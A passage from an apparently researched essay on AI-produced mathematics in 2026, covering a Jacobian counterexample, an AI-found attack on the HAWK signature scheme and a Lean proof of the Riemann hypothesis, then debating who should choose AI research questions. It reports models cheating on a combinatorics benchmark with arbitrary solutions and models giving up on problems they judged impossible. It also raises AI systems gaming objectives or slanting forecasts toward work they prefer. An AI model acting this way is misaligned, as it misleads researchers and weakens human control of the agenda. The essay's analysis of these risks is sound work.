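The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, so near any given point, it never sends two points to the same place. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The rest of the check is routine algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in Isabelle, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement. The conjecture also fails in every higher dimension, because the map can be extended with coordinates that it leaves unchanged.

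Finding the map by trying formulas at random would have been much harder. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant of a map like this could have degree 18, in which case about 1,300 of its coefficients would all have to be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the three formulas together have 360.

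### From an answer to an explanation

The formulas showed that the conjecture was false but not why such a map should exist. Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and on 21 July Tao published his own version, which he wrote as an exercise for himself. He wanted it to rely on as few apparent miracles as possible.

His explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial, L = as + bt, by a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et², to get a cubic. If a cubic has three different linear factors, it is the product of three different pairs of L and Q, because any of the three factors can be L.

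It also fails at close range, since making L slightly larger and Q slightly smaller can leave the product unchanged. Tao rules this out by allowing only pairs for which

a²e − abd + cb² = 1.

The left side is called the resultant, and it is zero exactly when L and Q have a common factor. Since it now has to be 1, L and Q never share a factor. If the cubic changes slightly, its factors move only slightly, and one can still tell which came from L. Two different pairs (L, Q) that are close together therefore can't have the same product.

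This gives a counterexample of sorts in four dimensions, but its inputs form a curved set instead of ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao removes one dimension by requiring the coefficient of s²t in the cubic to be 1. The remaining pairs correspond exactly to triples of freely chosen numbers, with polynomial formulas in both directions. This happens for only one of the three essentially different ways of removing a dimension. Tao checked it by calculation but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

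The three points in the announcement now make sense too. They come from the cubic

t(s − t/2)(s + t/2),

with L equal to t, s − t/2 and −s − t/2 in turn. The coefficients of s in these are 0, 1 and −1, which are the first coordinates of the three points.

People gained real understanding from this result. A reader who knows how to multiply polynomials can see where the failure comes from, and mathematicians can look for the same mechanism elsewhere. Tao noted that the conjecture was still open in two dimensions, which gave mathematicians a good reason to study why the third was needed. In about a day, the result went from a verified solution to one that other mathematicians can understand, two of the goals in the sequence Tao published a month later. It helped that the whole answer fits in three lines, and that Tao discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

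The result has no obvious practical use. Within mathematics, it also disproves the related Dixmier conjecture, as contributors to the mailing list SeqFan pointed out in *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)* (2026). Tao's exercise is a small example of a machine's answer giving people something worthwhile to do, though anyone who had spent years trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture may have felt differently.

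### A weakness in the signature scheme HAWK

HAWK is an experimental signature scheme designed to resist large quantum computers, which could forge RSA signatures. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names Léo Ducas as a member of the international team that developed it.

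Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Going from 128 bits to 64, for instance, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier, though it could still be expensive.

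The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to develop and verify the attack. *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that people mainly managed the project and checked the computations, and did not need to contribute expertise in cryptography. But they did choose the targets. The same project produced an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Willison (2026) reproduced some of the researchers' prompts. In one, a researcher complains that the models tend to think a problem is impossible and so don't try. In another, a researcher writes, "no we don't want to change the targets".

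HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The withdrawal is better evidence that the attack mattered than anything Anthropic could say about its own model. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so banks and governments that might have adopted it years later were spared having to replace it. They benefit even if nobody who works there reads the attack. The Quantum Insider adds that the standards agency's review exists to find such weaknesses, and that researchers had broken an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop.

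The benefit depended on who found the weakness and when. Suppose HAWK had become a standard and a hostile intelligence service had then found the same attack. The service would have had a reason to keep it secret, much as GCHQ kept its own version of RSA secret for 24 years. The same mathematics would have made signatures easier to forge, and the people relying on them would not have known. When a scheme is already in use, even an honest discoverer has to be careful, and usually tells the people responsible before publishing so that attackers don't learn of the weakness before anyone can replace the scheme.

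Many attackers, as well as defenders, could afford the $100,000 price. This qualifies the counter-view that people can benefit from results whoever chose the questions. When the benefit is practical use, one person's use of a result can be another person's loss, so it isn't enough to ask whether somebody could use it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which this function equals zero. Apart from a well-understood set, they all have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single line in the complex plane. This limits how irregular the primes can be. There is a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below x, and in 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for x above about 2,700 is less than

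√x × ln x / 8π.

For x = 10³⁰, that is about one part in five trillion.

Alpöge chose this problem long before he had an AI to help him. In his announcement of 20 November, he wrote that as a student he had secretly planned to work on it in later decades and had tried to learn every tool he might need. In the autumn of 2026 he combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude towards a similar situation for the primes. The model then surpassed him, and some of the most important steps use parts of mathematics in which he says he has little mastery.

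*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three parts:

1. Add up prime powers to x with certain weights and subtract the expected total. For suitable combinations of these sums, the difference never rises much above √x anywhere in some very long intervals, which can start as far out as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the difference higher than that, so there is no such zero.
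3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

The first part contains nearly all the difficulty. It uses long chains of theta lifts, each of which builds one highly symmetric function from another. Claude suggested that a sum of length X needs a chain of length √X, so a sum of length one million needs a chain of a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish mathematicians.

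His announcement was four pages long, and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. He had also produced versions in ordinary mathematical prose, but they ran to more than 250,000 pages and he considered it inappropriate to post them. Theorem 1 of one version began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

Dozens of people compiled the proof's code, since nobody could referee it by reading it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by members of the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports four checks. Before the proof existed, experts had vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The code compiled without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. One of these checkers, con-leche, comes with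 its own formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he had only just written it, while on leave.

With these checks done, mathematicians could rely on the theorem a day after seeing it, although none of them had read the proof.

Much of what mathematicians gained immediately came from their own earlier work. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that they had spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". One of these, Schoenfeld's bound, now holds unconditionally. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised hypothesis on which other theorems depend, including one which guarantees that Gary Miller's 1976 method for recognising primes is both fast and always correct. Engineers gain little from this, because the software that picks primes for RSA typically uses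 a faster, randomised method with a negligible chance of error. Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis anyway, and Pagel mentions that computers had checked the first 12 trillion cases.

### What mathematicians have extracted from the proof

Understanding has come more slowly, but it began almost immediately. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. In the guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) says he wrote it with the help of three companies' AI models. The guide deduces the hypothesis from the main inequality, works through the simplest case of the construction in full, and reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements, but proves none of those statements outright.

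Alpöge had predicted that the argument would soon become much simpler, and a shortened Lean proof appeared on 25 November. Olga Holtz followed a week later with a short derivation that builds on Rubinstein's guide and a simplification by Sernau. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) starts from an average of a sum over certain primes, taken only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and shows that this is enough to detect any zero off the line. The title slightly overstates what the paper does, since her abstract says that it does not derive the necessary arithmetic bound.

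Both accounts make the later parts of the argument readable, but not the hard estimate at the beginning. A mathematician can now see why such an estimate would prove the hypothesis, but would still have to trust the Lean check that the estimate holds. Pagel writes that valuable new links between branches of mathematics are probably hidden in the code and that no one knows where. The guides have already narrowed the search, because most of the new ideas are probably in the chains of theta lifts. But turning those ideas into methods that people can use on other problems could take years.

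*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a post in which Tao ranked three results from the same day by how well people had digested them. He put a readable proof of blowup in the Euler equations without an outside force first, a readable but incomplete argument for the Navier–Stokes equations second, and the Riemann proof last. By this measure, the most famous of the three had so far given people the least. The Jacobian counterexample, with its three lines of formulas, would have ranked far above it.

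The proof also both added to and took away from the value people find in doing mathematics. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had had a great time together, but that he had lost "a principal guiding light". When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge, the audience barely fit in the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Others had less to enjoy. On the day of the announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the generalised hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that Vakil had planned to wait another year. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to help find problems in the draft.

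A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal and that mathematics is not a race to be first "by button pressing". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) says that people who want to prove theorems for personal glory have chosen the wrong time, while those who want to understand have much to look forward to. That is probably right for established mathematicians who can choose what to study, but it is less comforting for a student who needs results of their own to get a job.

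### Many results at once

Each of these results received much attention. A test in algebraic combinatorics gives a better idea of what happens when many answers arrive. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) collected 29 open problems. Solving most of them means finding a simple rule that explains the coefficients of certain polynomials.

A solved problem shows what Cainelli and colleagues wanted. There are five ways to walk from one corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite corner, moving only up or right and never going below the diagonal. The coefficients of 1 + 2q + q² + q³, a polynomial from algebra, also add up to five. Each coefficient counts the paths with a given number of whole squares between them and the diagonal. One path has none, two have one, one has two and one has three. A program could also match the coefficients by assigning the values 0,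 1, 1, 2 and 3 to the paths in an arbitrary order, but that would explain nothing. Cainelli and colleagues call this cheating, and they found no formal criterion that separates it from a real solution. Even a Lean proof that the numbers match wouldn't rule it out.

The researchers gave the publicly available GPT-6 Astra two hours per problem, and it solved none. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21, and the researchers consider 10 of these genuine. At least four others relied on some form of cheating. Models can recognise cheating, though. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 51 honest and 51 dishonest solutions to invented problems, taking less than 14 seconds for each.

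That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to filter machine-made mathematics with little effort. But although the judge made no errors on 51 dishonest solutions, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, more than the 4% allowable in the earlier example of theorem mining. The judge also had a description of what people wanted and a list of known ways to cheat.

Even the genuine solutions were poorly written and needed substantial work before others could use them. Cainelli and colleagues conclude that AI-generated proofs and counterexamples are "neither inherently good nor inherently bad", and that their value depends on how mathematicians work with them and what incentives mathematicians face. They propose giving the raw solutions to researchers who want to digest them, and letting those researchers write the papers and give the talks. They also want mathematicians to give more credit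 for choosing good questions.

Their conclusion fits the Jacobian and Riemann results well, since much of what people learned came from work done after the machine had finished. It needs a small change for HAWK, because the attack's value depended much less on how well mathematicians understood it than on whether the scheme's designers heard about it before an attacker did.

### How much the choice of problem mattered

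People chose the problem in all three cases. Even when Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, the same problem given to the machine in Minsky's thought experiment, it worked with a person who was also free to stop. The results show that machine-made proofs can benefit people, but not that people would benefit if machines chose the problems.

The choice of problem could matter less for some results than for others. If an undirected program had produced the Jacobian map with its determinant and the three points, any expert in the field would have recognised what it was. Software could have too, by comparing the program's results with a list of open conjectures, but only because people had already put the conjecture on the list.

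The Riemann proof depended much more on people having wanted it. Within a day or two, volunteers had compiled it, compared its statement with Mathlib's and started writing guides, because they had cared about the answer for most of their lives. A proof of the same length about n-cohesive rings could pass all the same checks, but dozens of people probably wouldn't stay up to run them.

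## Who should choose the questions for AI research

Staff at Anthropic set the company's models to work on the Jacobian conjecture, HAWK and the Riemann hypothesis. The results mattered to many people outside the company who had no say in choosing the problems. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about who should set a research agenda, although they had only human researchers in mind.

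### Planning research or leaving it alone

The physicist J. D. Bernal wanted society to direct science towards its needs. In his 1938 essay *The Social Function of Science*, published a year before his book of the same name, he argued that starvation, slavery and war continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He also wanted a well-funded drive against problems that still seemed to have no remedy, including some diseases. As a Marxist, he looked forward to "conscious control of the whole of social life". But he thought scientists already served a common purpose willingly rather than under orders, relying on one another's honest advice, and he wanted the rest of society to work in the same way.

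According to Fehér's *Science and Liberalism*, Bernal's book drew the chemist Michael Polanyi into the debate. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi compared research to a jigsaw puzzle. If the helpers divide the pieces and work separately, they get almost nowhere, because few of any one helper's pieces fit together. They do much better around one table, where everyone sees each piece go in and looks for the next opening. If a director told them all what to do, the group would be limited to what that one person could see.

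Scientists cooperate in the same way by reading each other's results. Polanyi says each one picks a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy, and judges its importance by the profession's standards. These include plausibility, accuracy, wide scope, an interesting subject and originality. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, including neighbouring fields, but together these overlapping areas cover the whole.

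Polanyi thought nobody could steer this process towards public benefit, because nobody could foresee the benefits. When asked in a BBC discussion in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity, which Einstein had published forty years earlier. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Hardy had made a similar mistake about number theory. But the bomb is an awkward example for Polanyi, because it came from a centrally directed project with a practical aim.

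Polanyi's other evidence is weaker. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. He helped to compile the list for chemistry, found it vague and trivial, and reported that the exercise had almost no effect. He concluded that a central authority cannot do better than scientists choosing for themselves, but one unsuccessful exercise is little evidence for such a general claim.

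In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher looked for a position between planning and independence. He argued that science cannot simply aim at truth, because there are too many truths and only some are significant, and that which ones are significant depends on people's concerns. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (Keren 2013) gives medical research as an example. Critics say that only 10% of research funding goes to diseases that cause 90% of the global disease burden, and Kitcher wanted a standard that would explain what is wrong with that.

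His standard is an imaginary procedure, which the philosopher Dale Jamieson summarises in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility*:

1. Citizens with different preferences learn what various lines of research might offer, listen to one another's needs and revise their preferences.
2. They decide which issues they want research to address and how much each one matters.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success.
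4. A disinterested arbitrator draws up possible agendas.
5. The citizens vote for the agenda that best reflects the wishes of the community.

Nobody has to carry out these steps. Science is "well-ordered" if its real priorities match those the steps would produce. Kitcher contrasts this with "vulgar democracy", which follows people's preferences however poorly informed. According to American Scientist, he calls the present arrangement "external elitism" because scientists make the decisions together with the outsiders who pay for the research. AI companies' work on famous problems fits this description well, except that the scientists and the people paying them often belong to the same firm.

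The weakness of an imaginary vote is that nobody knows the result. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science*, concludes that it therefore provides no benchmark for real agendas. Keren adds that valuing democracy does not commit anyone to settling every question democratically, even in imagination. Jamieson doubts that the procedure would protect basic research, since the citizens might give up "cosmology in favor of cosmetology". These are strong objections to using the procedure to set a detailed budget. They matter less in extreme cases, because it is hard to believe that informed citizens who listened to one another would choose anything like the 10% and 90% split.

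### What each view assumes about the researcher

Bernal relied on researchers who shared society's purposes and could advise against a bad plan. A machine needs no persuading to work on a problem, but the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* are a reason not to assume that it has the purpose its developers intended. Also, if a machine obediently carried out every plan without comment, the planners would lose the honest advice Bernal was counting on.

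Polanyi's jigsaw analogy depends on helpers noticing different openings. A thousand copies of one model may all find the same ones, so the extra copies would add speed but little independent judgement. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's agents built on each other's results, much as Polanyi recommended, but the company's staff directed them, and he opposed that kind of central authority.

Polanyi's advice to leave scientists alone also depended on the scientific community judging their work. Minimo looks for problems that are neither too hard nor too easy, as his scientists do, but no community has taught it which of those problems are worth solving. So one could accept everything Polanyi wrote about scientists without wanting machines to have the same freedom. His argument that nobody can predict the uses of a discovery still applies to machines, because it doesn't depend on who makes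 the discovery.

Kitcher's view is the easiest to apply to a machine, because the researcher's wishes play no part in his procedure. But the citizens rely on experts to tell them what each line of research might achieve. If the same AI system supplied these forecasts and then did the research, it could influence the agenda by being optimistic about the work it was inclined to do, so the citizens would also need forecasts from somebody else.

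### Curiosity and surprise as numbers

Some researchers want to give machines their own versions of scientific curiosity. The physicist Mario Krenn led the experiment in which more than 100 scientists rated research ideas from an AI. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), he and the philosopher Heather Champion propose translating curiosity, surprise, interest and understanding into objectives that a computer can calculate. They want these objectives to apply equally to people and machines.

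Their main reason is that an artificial scientist would need something that serves the same function as these traits in good human scientists, and a programmer cannot build it from a vague word. Krenn learned this from his own research. His programs designed quantum experiments that no physicist had thought of, but it usually took weeks to understand why a design worked. He wanted software that would help, but realised that he could not say what understanding was. The philosopher Henk de Regt's answer was, roughly, that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculations.

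This definition from philosophy led Krenn's team to develop Theseus, a program that represents designs as graphs and removes everything unnecessary. The researchers immediately saw why one of its solutions worked and extended the idea to more complicated cases.

Computer scientists already have simple measures for some of the other traits. In one approach to curiosity, a program playing a video game gets a reward for actions whose consequences it can't predict well. Such programs learn to play many games without using the score. Another measure, Bayesian surprise, is how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. To calculate it, one takes each possibility and works out

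new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability),

then adds up the results. Suppose a program is 50% sure of a conjecture, and a calculation makes it 95% sure. The two possibilities are that the conjecture is true and that it is false, so the surprise is

0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits.

This is better than rewarding a program for finding anything improbable. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, but if the program was already certain that the coin was fair, it learns nothing about the coin and scores zero.

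However, the score is the same whether the conjecture is the Riemann hypothesis or a statement about n-cohesive rings. The measure ignores what people care about, so a program that maximised it could spend years on surprises that matter to nobody. Measuring interest might work better. Krenn and Champion report that psychologists describe interest as a combination of novelty and complexity with the impression that one could understand the idea. But whether an idea seems understandable depends on the observer, so a measure of interest that suits machines may not suit people. Krenn's team has more than 4,000 ratings from scientists and still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

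Krenn and Champion want people, not these measures, to set the "grand directions" and decide how to distribute resources, taking account of ethics and society's needs. Scientists would need ways to verify and interpret discoveries, and to notice when a machine avoids part of a subject because of how its developers designed it. They would also have to prevent machines from gaming their objectives and prepare for dangerous discoveries, such as a bioweapon that is easy to reproduce. Most of these safeguards are still questions for future research. It is also unclear how much control people would gain by setting a grand direction. If they assigned a machine to algebra and left the rest to a measure of surprise, it could spend the whole budget on n-cohesive rings and still be following its instructions.

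### Mathematicians who want a part in the choice

Many mathematicians want more influence over which questions AI research pursues. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, describes mathematicians' freedom to choose their own questions as a key source of the subject's strength. It warns that technology companies may favour questions that suit automation over those that experts consider deep.

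The group says companies' priorities may differ from mathematicians' because companies can use mathematics to train general-purpose models. Computers can check formal proofs without human help, which provides an almost unlimited supply of feedback for training. A company that wants training material may prefer many routine problems to one good one.

Several of the declaration's recommendations would affect who chooses:

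- Mathematical organisations and funders should support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are financially and administratively independent of industry.
- Governments should pay for public computing, so that researchers have an alternative to companies' systems.
- Mathematicians who work with companies should have access to legal advice, because companies usually have the stronger bargaining position.
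- Individuals should consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary tool would be enough, even if it delays their results.

The working group acknowledges that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but no comparable role in companies' decisions. Its proposals could give mathematicians their own machines, but no control over anyone else's. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for one problem. A public laboratory might struggle to match that, but it would not need to if it chose questions that companies had no reason to pursue.

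In *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026), the geometer Helmut Hofer suggests that each mathematician who works with AI should keep a file of corrections, failed approaches and useful questions for the AI to consult in later work. For example, if a model keeps replacing a difficult question with an easier, related one, the mathematician would record the correction, the reason for it, and a question to ask if it happens again. The model would add entries only with the mathematician's approval, and the mathematician would decide which parts of the file to share.

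Hofer argues that people should help choose the questions machines work on. Computing, energy and the time to check results are limited, so somebody has to judge what is worth doing, and others have to be able to challenge that judgement. He doesn't want the future of pure mathematics to depend on immediate usefulness, and he thinks mathematicians should be free to follow different ideas of what matters.

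There is little evidence so far that profiles help. Hofer asked a model with access to his profile whether a kind of geometry he had developed might be useful in AI, and it led him to a paper he hadn't known about that already used the geometry. A model without the profile might have found the same paper. In his small, informal comparisons, the model often explored a given area about as well without the profile's instructions on how to work. He proposes proper comparisons and warns that a profile could preserve a mistake or send many people towards the same fashionable ideas.

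A detailed profile would also reveal what a mathematician was trying to do before they had a theorem to publish. After the dispute over whether OpenAI's model had benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, mathematicians have reason to ask where such a profile is stored and who can read it.

### Whose purposes should count

These proposals all give people a part in choosing the questions, but not the same people. Krenn and Champion have society in mind, the Leiden group mostly mathematicians, and Hofer each researcher. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) is useful here because it separates several things that a system might try to follow. Suppose a student asks an AI to prove a lemma and makes a typing error that turns it into a triviality:

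- If the AI follows her *instructions* literally, it proves the triviality.
- If it follows her *intentions*, it notices the error and proves the lemma she meant.
- If it serves her *interests*, it may give her a hint instead, because she will learn more by finding the proof herself.
- If it follows moral *values*, it also considers other people, for instance a fellow student who has told her in confidence about a proof of the same lemma.

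According to *Position* (2024), Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, but people disagree about values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that alignment research has tended to consider one person giving orders to one machine. Everyone affected has to agree on principles, which is a political task as well as a technical one, or some people will impose their views on others.

An invented example shows how much it can matter whose purposes count. A company has 1,000 hours of machine time to divide among four projects: proving a lemma that one user needs, attacking a famous conjecture, explaining existing machine proofs, and testing signature schemes for weaknesses. Each party gives each project a weight, w. The benefit from spending h hours on a project is w × √h, so quadrupling the hours only doubles the benefit.

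A party gets the most total benefit when one more hour would be worth the same on every project it cares about. This happens when the hours are proportional to w². The user gives the lemma a weight of 3 and the explanations a weight of 1, so she would divide the hours 9 to 1. The table shows the best division for each party, with the weights in brackets.

| Whose purposes | User's lemma | Famous conjecture | Explanations | Signature schemes |
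|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | 900 (3) | 0 (0) | 100 (1) | 0 (0) |
| The company's | 100 (1) | 900 (3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| The profession's | 400 (2) | 100 (1) | 400 (2) | 100 (1) |
| The public's | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 100 (1) | 900 (3) |

Each party would get a total benefit of 100 if it divided the 1,000 hours itself. For the user, this is 3 × √900 + 1 × √100 = 90 + 10. If the company decides, the user gets only 30, the profession gets 50 and the public gets nothing, although people chose every project. If a machine spent all 1,000 hours on n-cohesive rings, every party would get zero.

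Averaging the four divisions gives the projects 350, 250, 150 and 250 hours. The user then gets about 68, the company 66, the profession 94 and the public 60. Each gets more than half of what it could have had, because the first hours on a project are worth the most. A compromise would be less attractive if a project were useless until finished, as an attempt to settle a famous conjecture may be.

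Real companies' purposes are more mixed than those in the table. For instance, Anthropic paid for the attack on HAWK, which helped the public. The average also uses each party's existing weights, whereas Kitcher would have the parties learn more and listen to one another before settling on weights. Members of the public might care more about explanations after hearing how hard it is to build on a proof that nobody understands.

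### Who steers AI research now

The best figures on how much research AI already leads concern AI development, not mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic measured AI involvement in its work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. A model leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated them. The second copy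 rated none of the work as fully autonomous, but it rated Claude as at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, and written records may leave out what people contributed in conversation. The company plans to give independent evaluators inside access to check such figures. But even an accurate figure would not show who set the agenda, because Claude could lead all of the work without choosing any of the questions if people wrote every high-level prompt. The growth from less than 1% to 26% in six months does suggest that people are giving up many of the smaller decisions that come after the prompt.

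Mathematicians could also hand over part of the agenda to AI without deciding to, because they have so many machine results to read. Hofer reports that OpenAI's catalogue of results listed 719 manuscripts on 22 October, with Lean versions of only about 42% of the main results. If readers ask a model which manuscripts to read, they are letting it choose some of the questions they will work on.

### Machines that explain, or separate mathematics

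Asvin G., a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, describes two possible futures in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*. Both follow from a difference between people and computers, which he illustrates with a puzzle. The puzzle is whether dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person would instead notice that the two removed corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible.

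People need ideas like the colouring because they are slow and can keep only a few things in mind. A machine can run far longer searches, so it needs such ideas less. Asvin G. imagined an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in 10,000 pages of Lean without giving any insight into why it is true. The real proof was much longer than that, although mathematicians have begun to extract ideas from it.

In one of his futures, machines learn to explain their results. They would find the equivalent of the colouring and express it in a way that suits the reader, so they would have to understand how people think as well as the mathematics. Krenn and Champion propose something similar, which they call Teacher AI. It would draw diagrams, set exercises, answer questions and keep track of what its students had understood.

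Krenn's work shows why such a teacher may be necessary. His team used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational wave detectors that should be more sensitive than the best human designs. The researchers could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year they still didn't understand why the designs worked. A teacher might not have helped, since some designs may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow.

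For now, people and machines share the work of explaining. Earlier in 2026 Alpöge announced a long AI-generated argument that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which is an old problem in geometry. On 29 September the mathematician Engel posted a self-contained geometric construction. According to Hofer, Engel used ChatGPT while exploring and drafting, and checked the mathematics independently.

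In the other future, machines prove the theorems that matter for applications, while people do mathematics for pleasure and company, as they still play chess. Asvin G. finds both futures appealing and thinks they may well happen together. After such a split, people might still direct the machines, because somebody would still decide which applications mattered. But if mathematicians worked only for their own enjoyment, they would lose the influence that the Leiden group wants for them, and those who paid for the machines would have fewer experts to answer to.

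People could also study a separate machine mathematics as an experiment. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), Asaf Hadari and Thomas Koberda suggest setting up several communities of AI agents with different vocabularies, memories and ways of cooperating, and letting them develop their own mathematics. If most communities arrived at something like the concept of a group, that would suggest the concept is more than an accident of human history. Otherwise, people might learn that mathematics can do without an idea they had thought indispensable.

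In this experiment, machines would choose many of their own definitions and conjectures. People could learn from comparing those choices even if they never used the theorems. The experiment would be difficult to do well, because models trained on human mathematics might agree only because they were trained on the same texts. It may also be hard to recognise a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form, and the computing could be expensive.

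Hadari and Koberda also ask why people should go on doing mathematics if machines no longer need them. They consider the extreme case where human mathematicians can never again contribute to the frontier of research, even with AI's help. Their argument starts from the moral commitments that human flourishing is an end in itself, that taking part in intellectual life is important to it, and that the present generation has obligations to future ones. They add that people learn to do mathematics through something like an apprenticeship, which each generation has to pass on to the next. They conclude that the present generation should not let it disappear, and that nobody can assume machines could restore it.

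They accept that people may never again produce the most advanced results, and they are not defending today's journals, departments or careers. The argument supports giving people the opportunity to do mathematics, but it doesn't settle how much a society should spend on this when it also has to pay for hospitals. The opportunity also wouldn't by itself give mathematicians any say in what machines work on.

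Hadari and Koberda use self-governance to mean that communities should have a real part in choosing their questions and standards, and should be able to examine, question and replace the systems they rely on. They don't object to depending on machines, since everyone already depends on colleagues, books and instruments. Self-governance gives even a society that cares only about useful results a reason to keep training mathematicians. People can challenge a machine's choice of questions only if they can recognise a better one, and they learn to do that largely by working on questions themselves.
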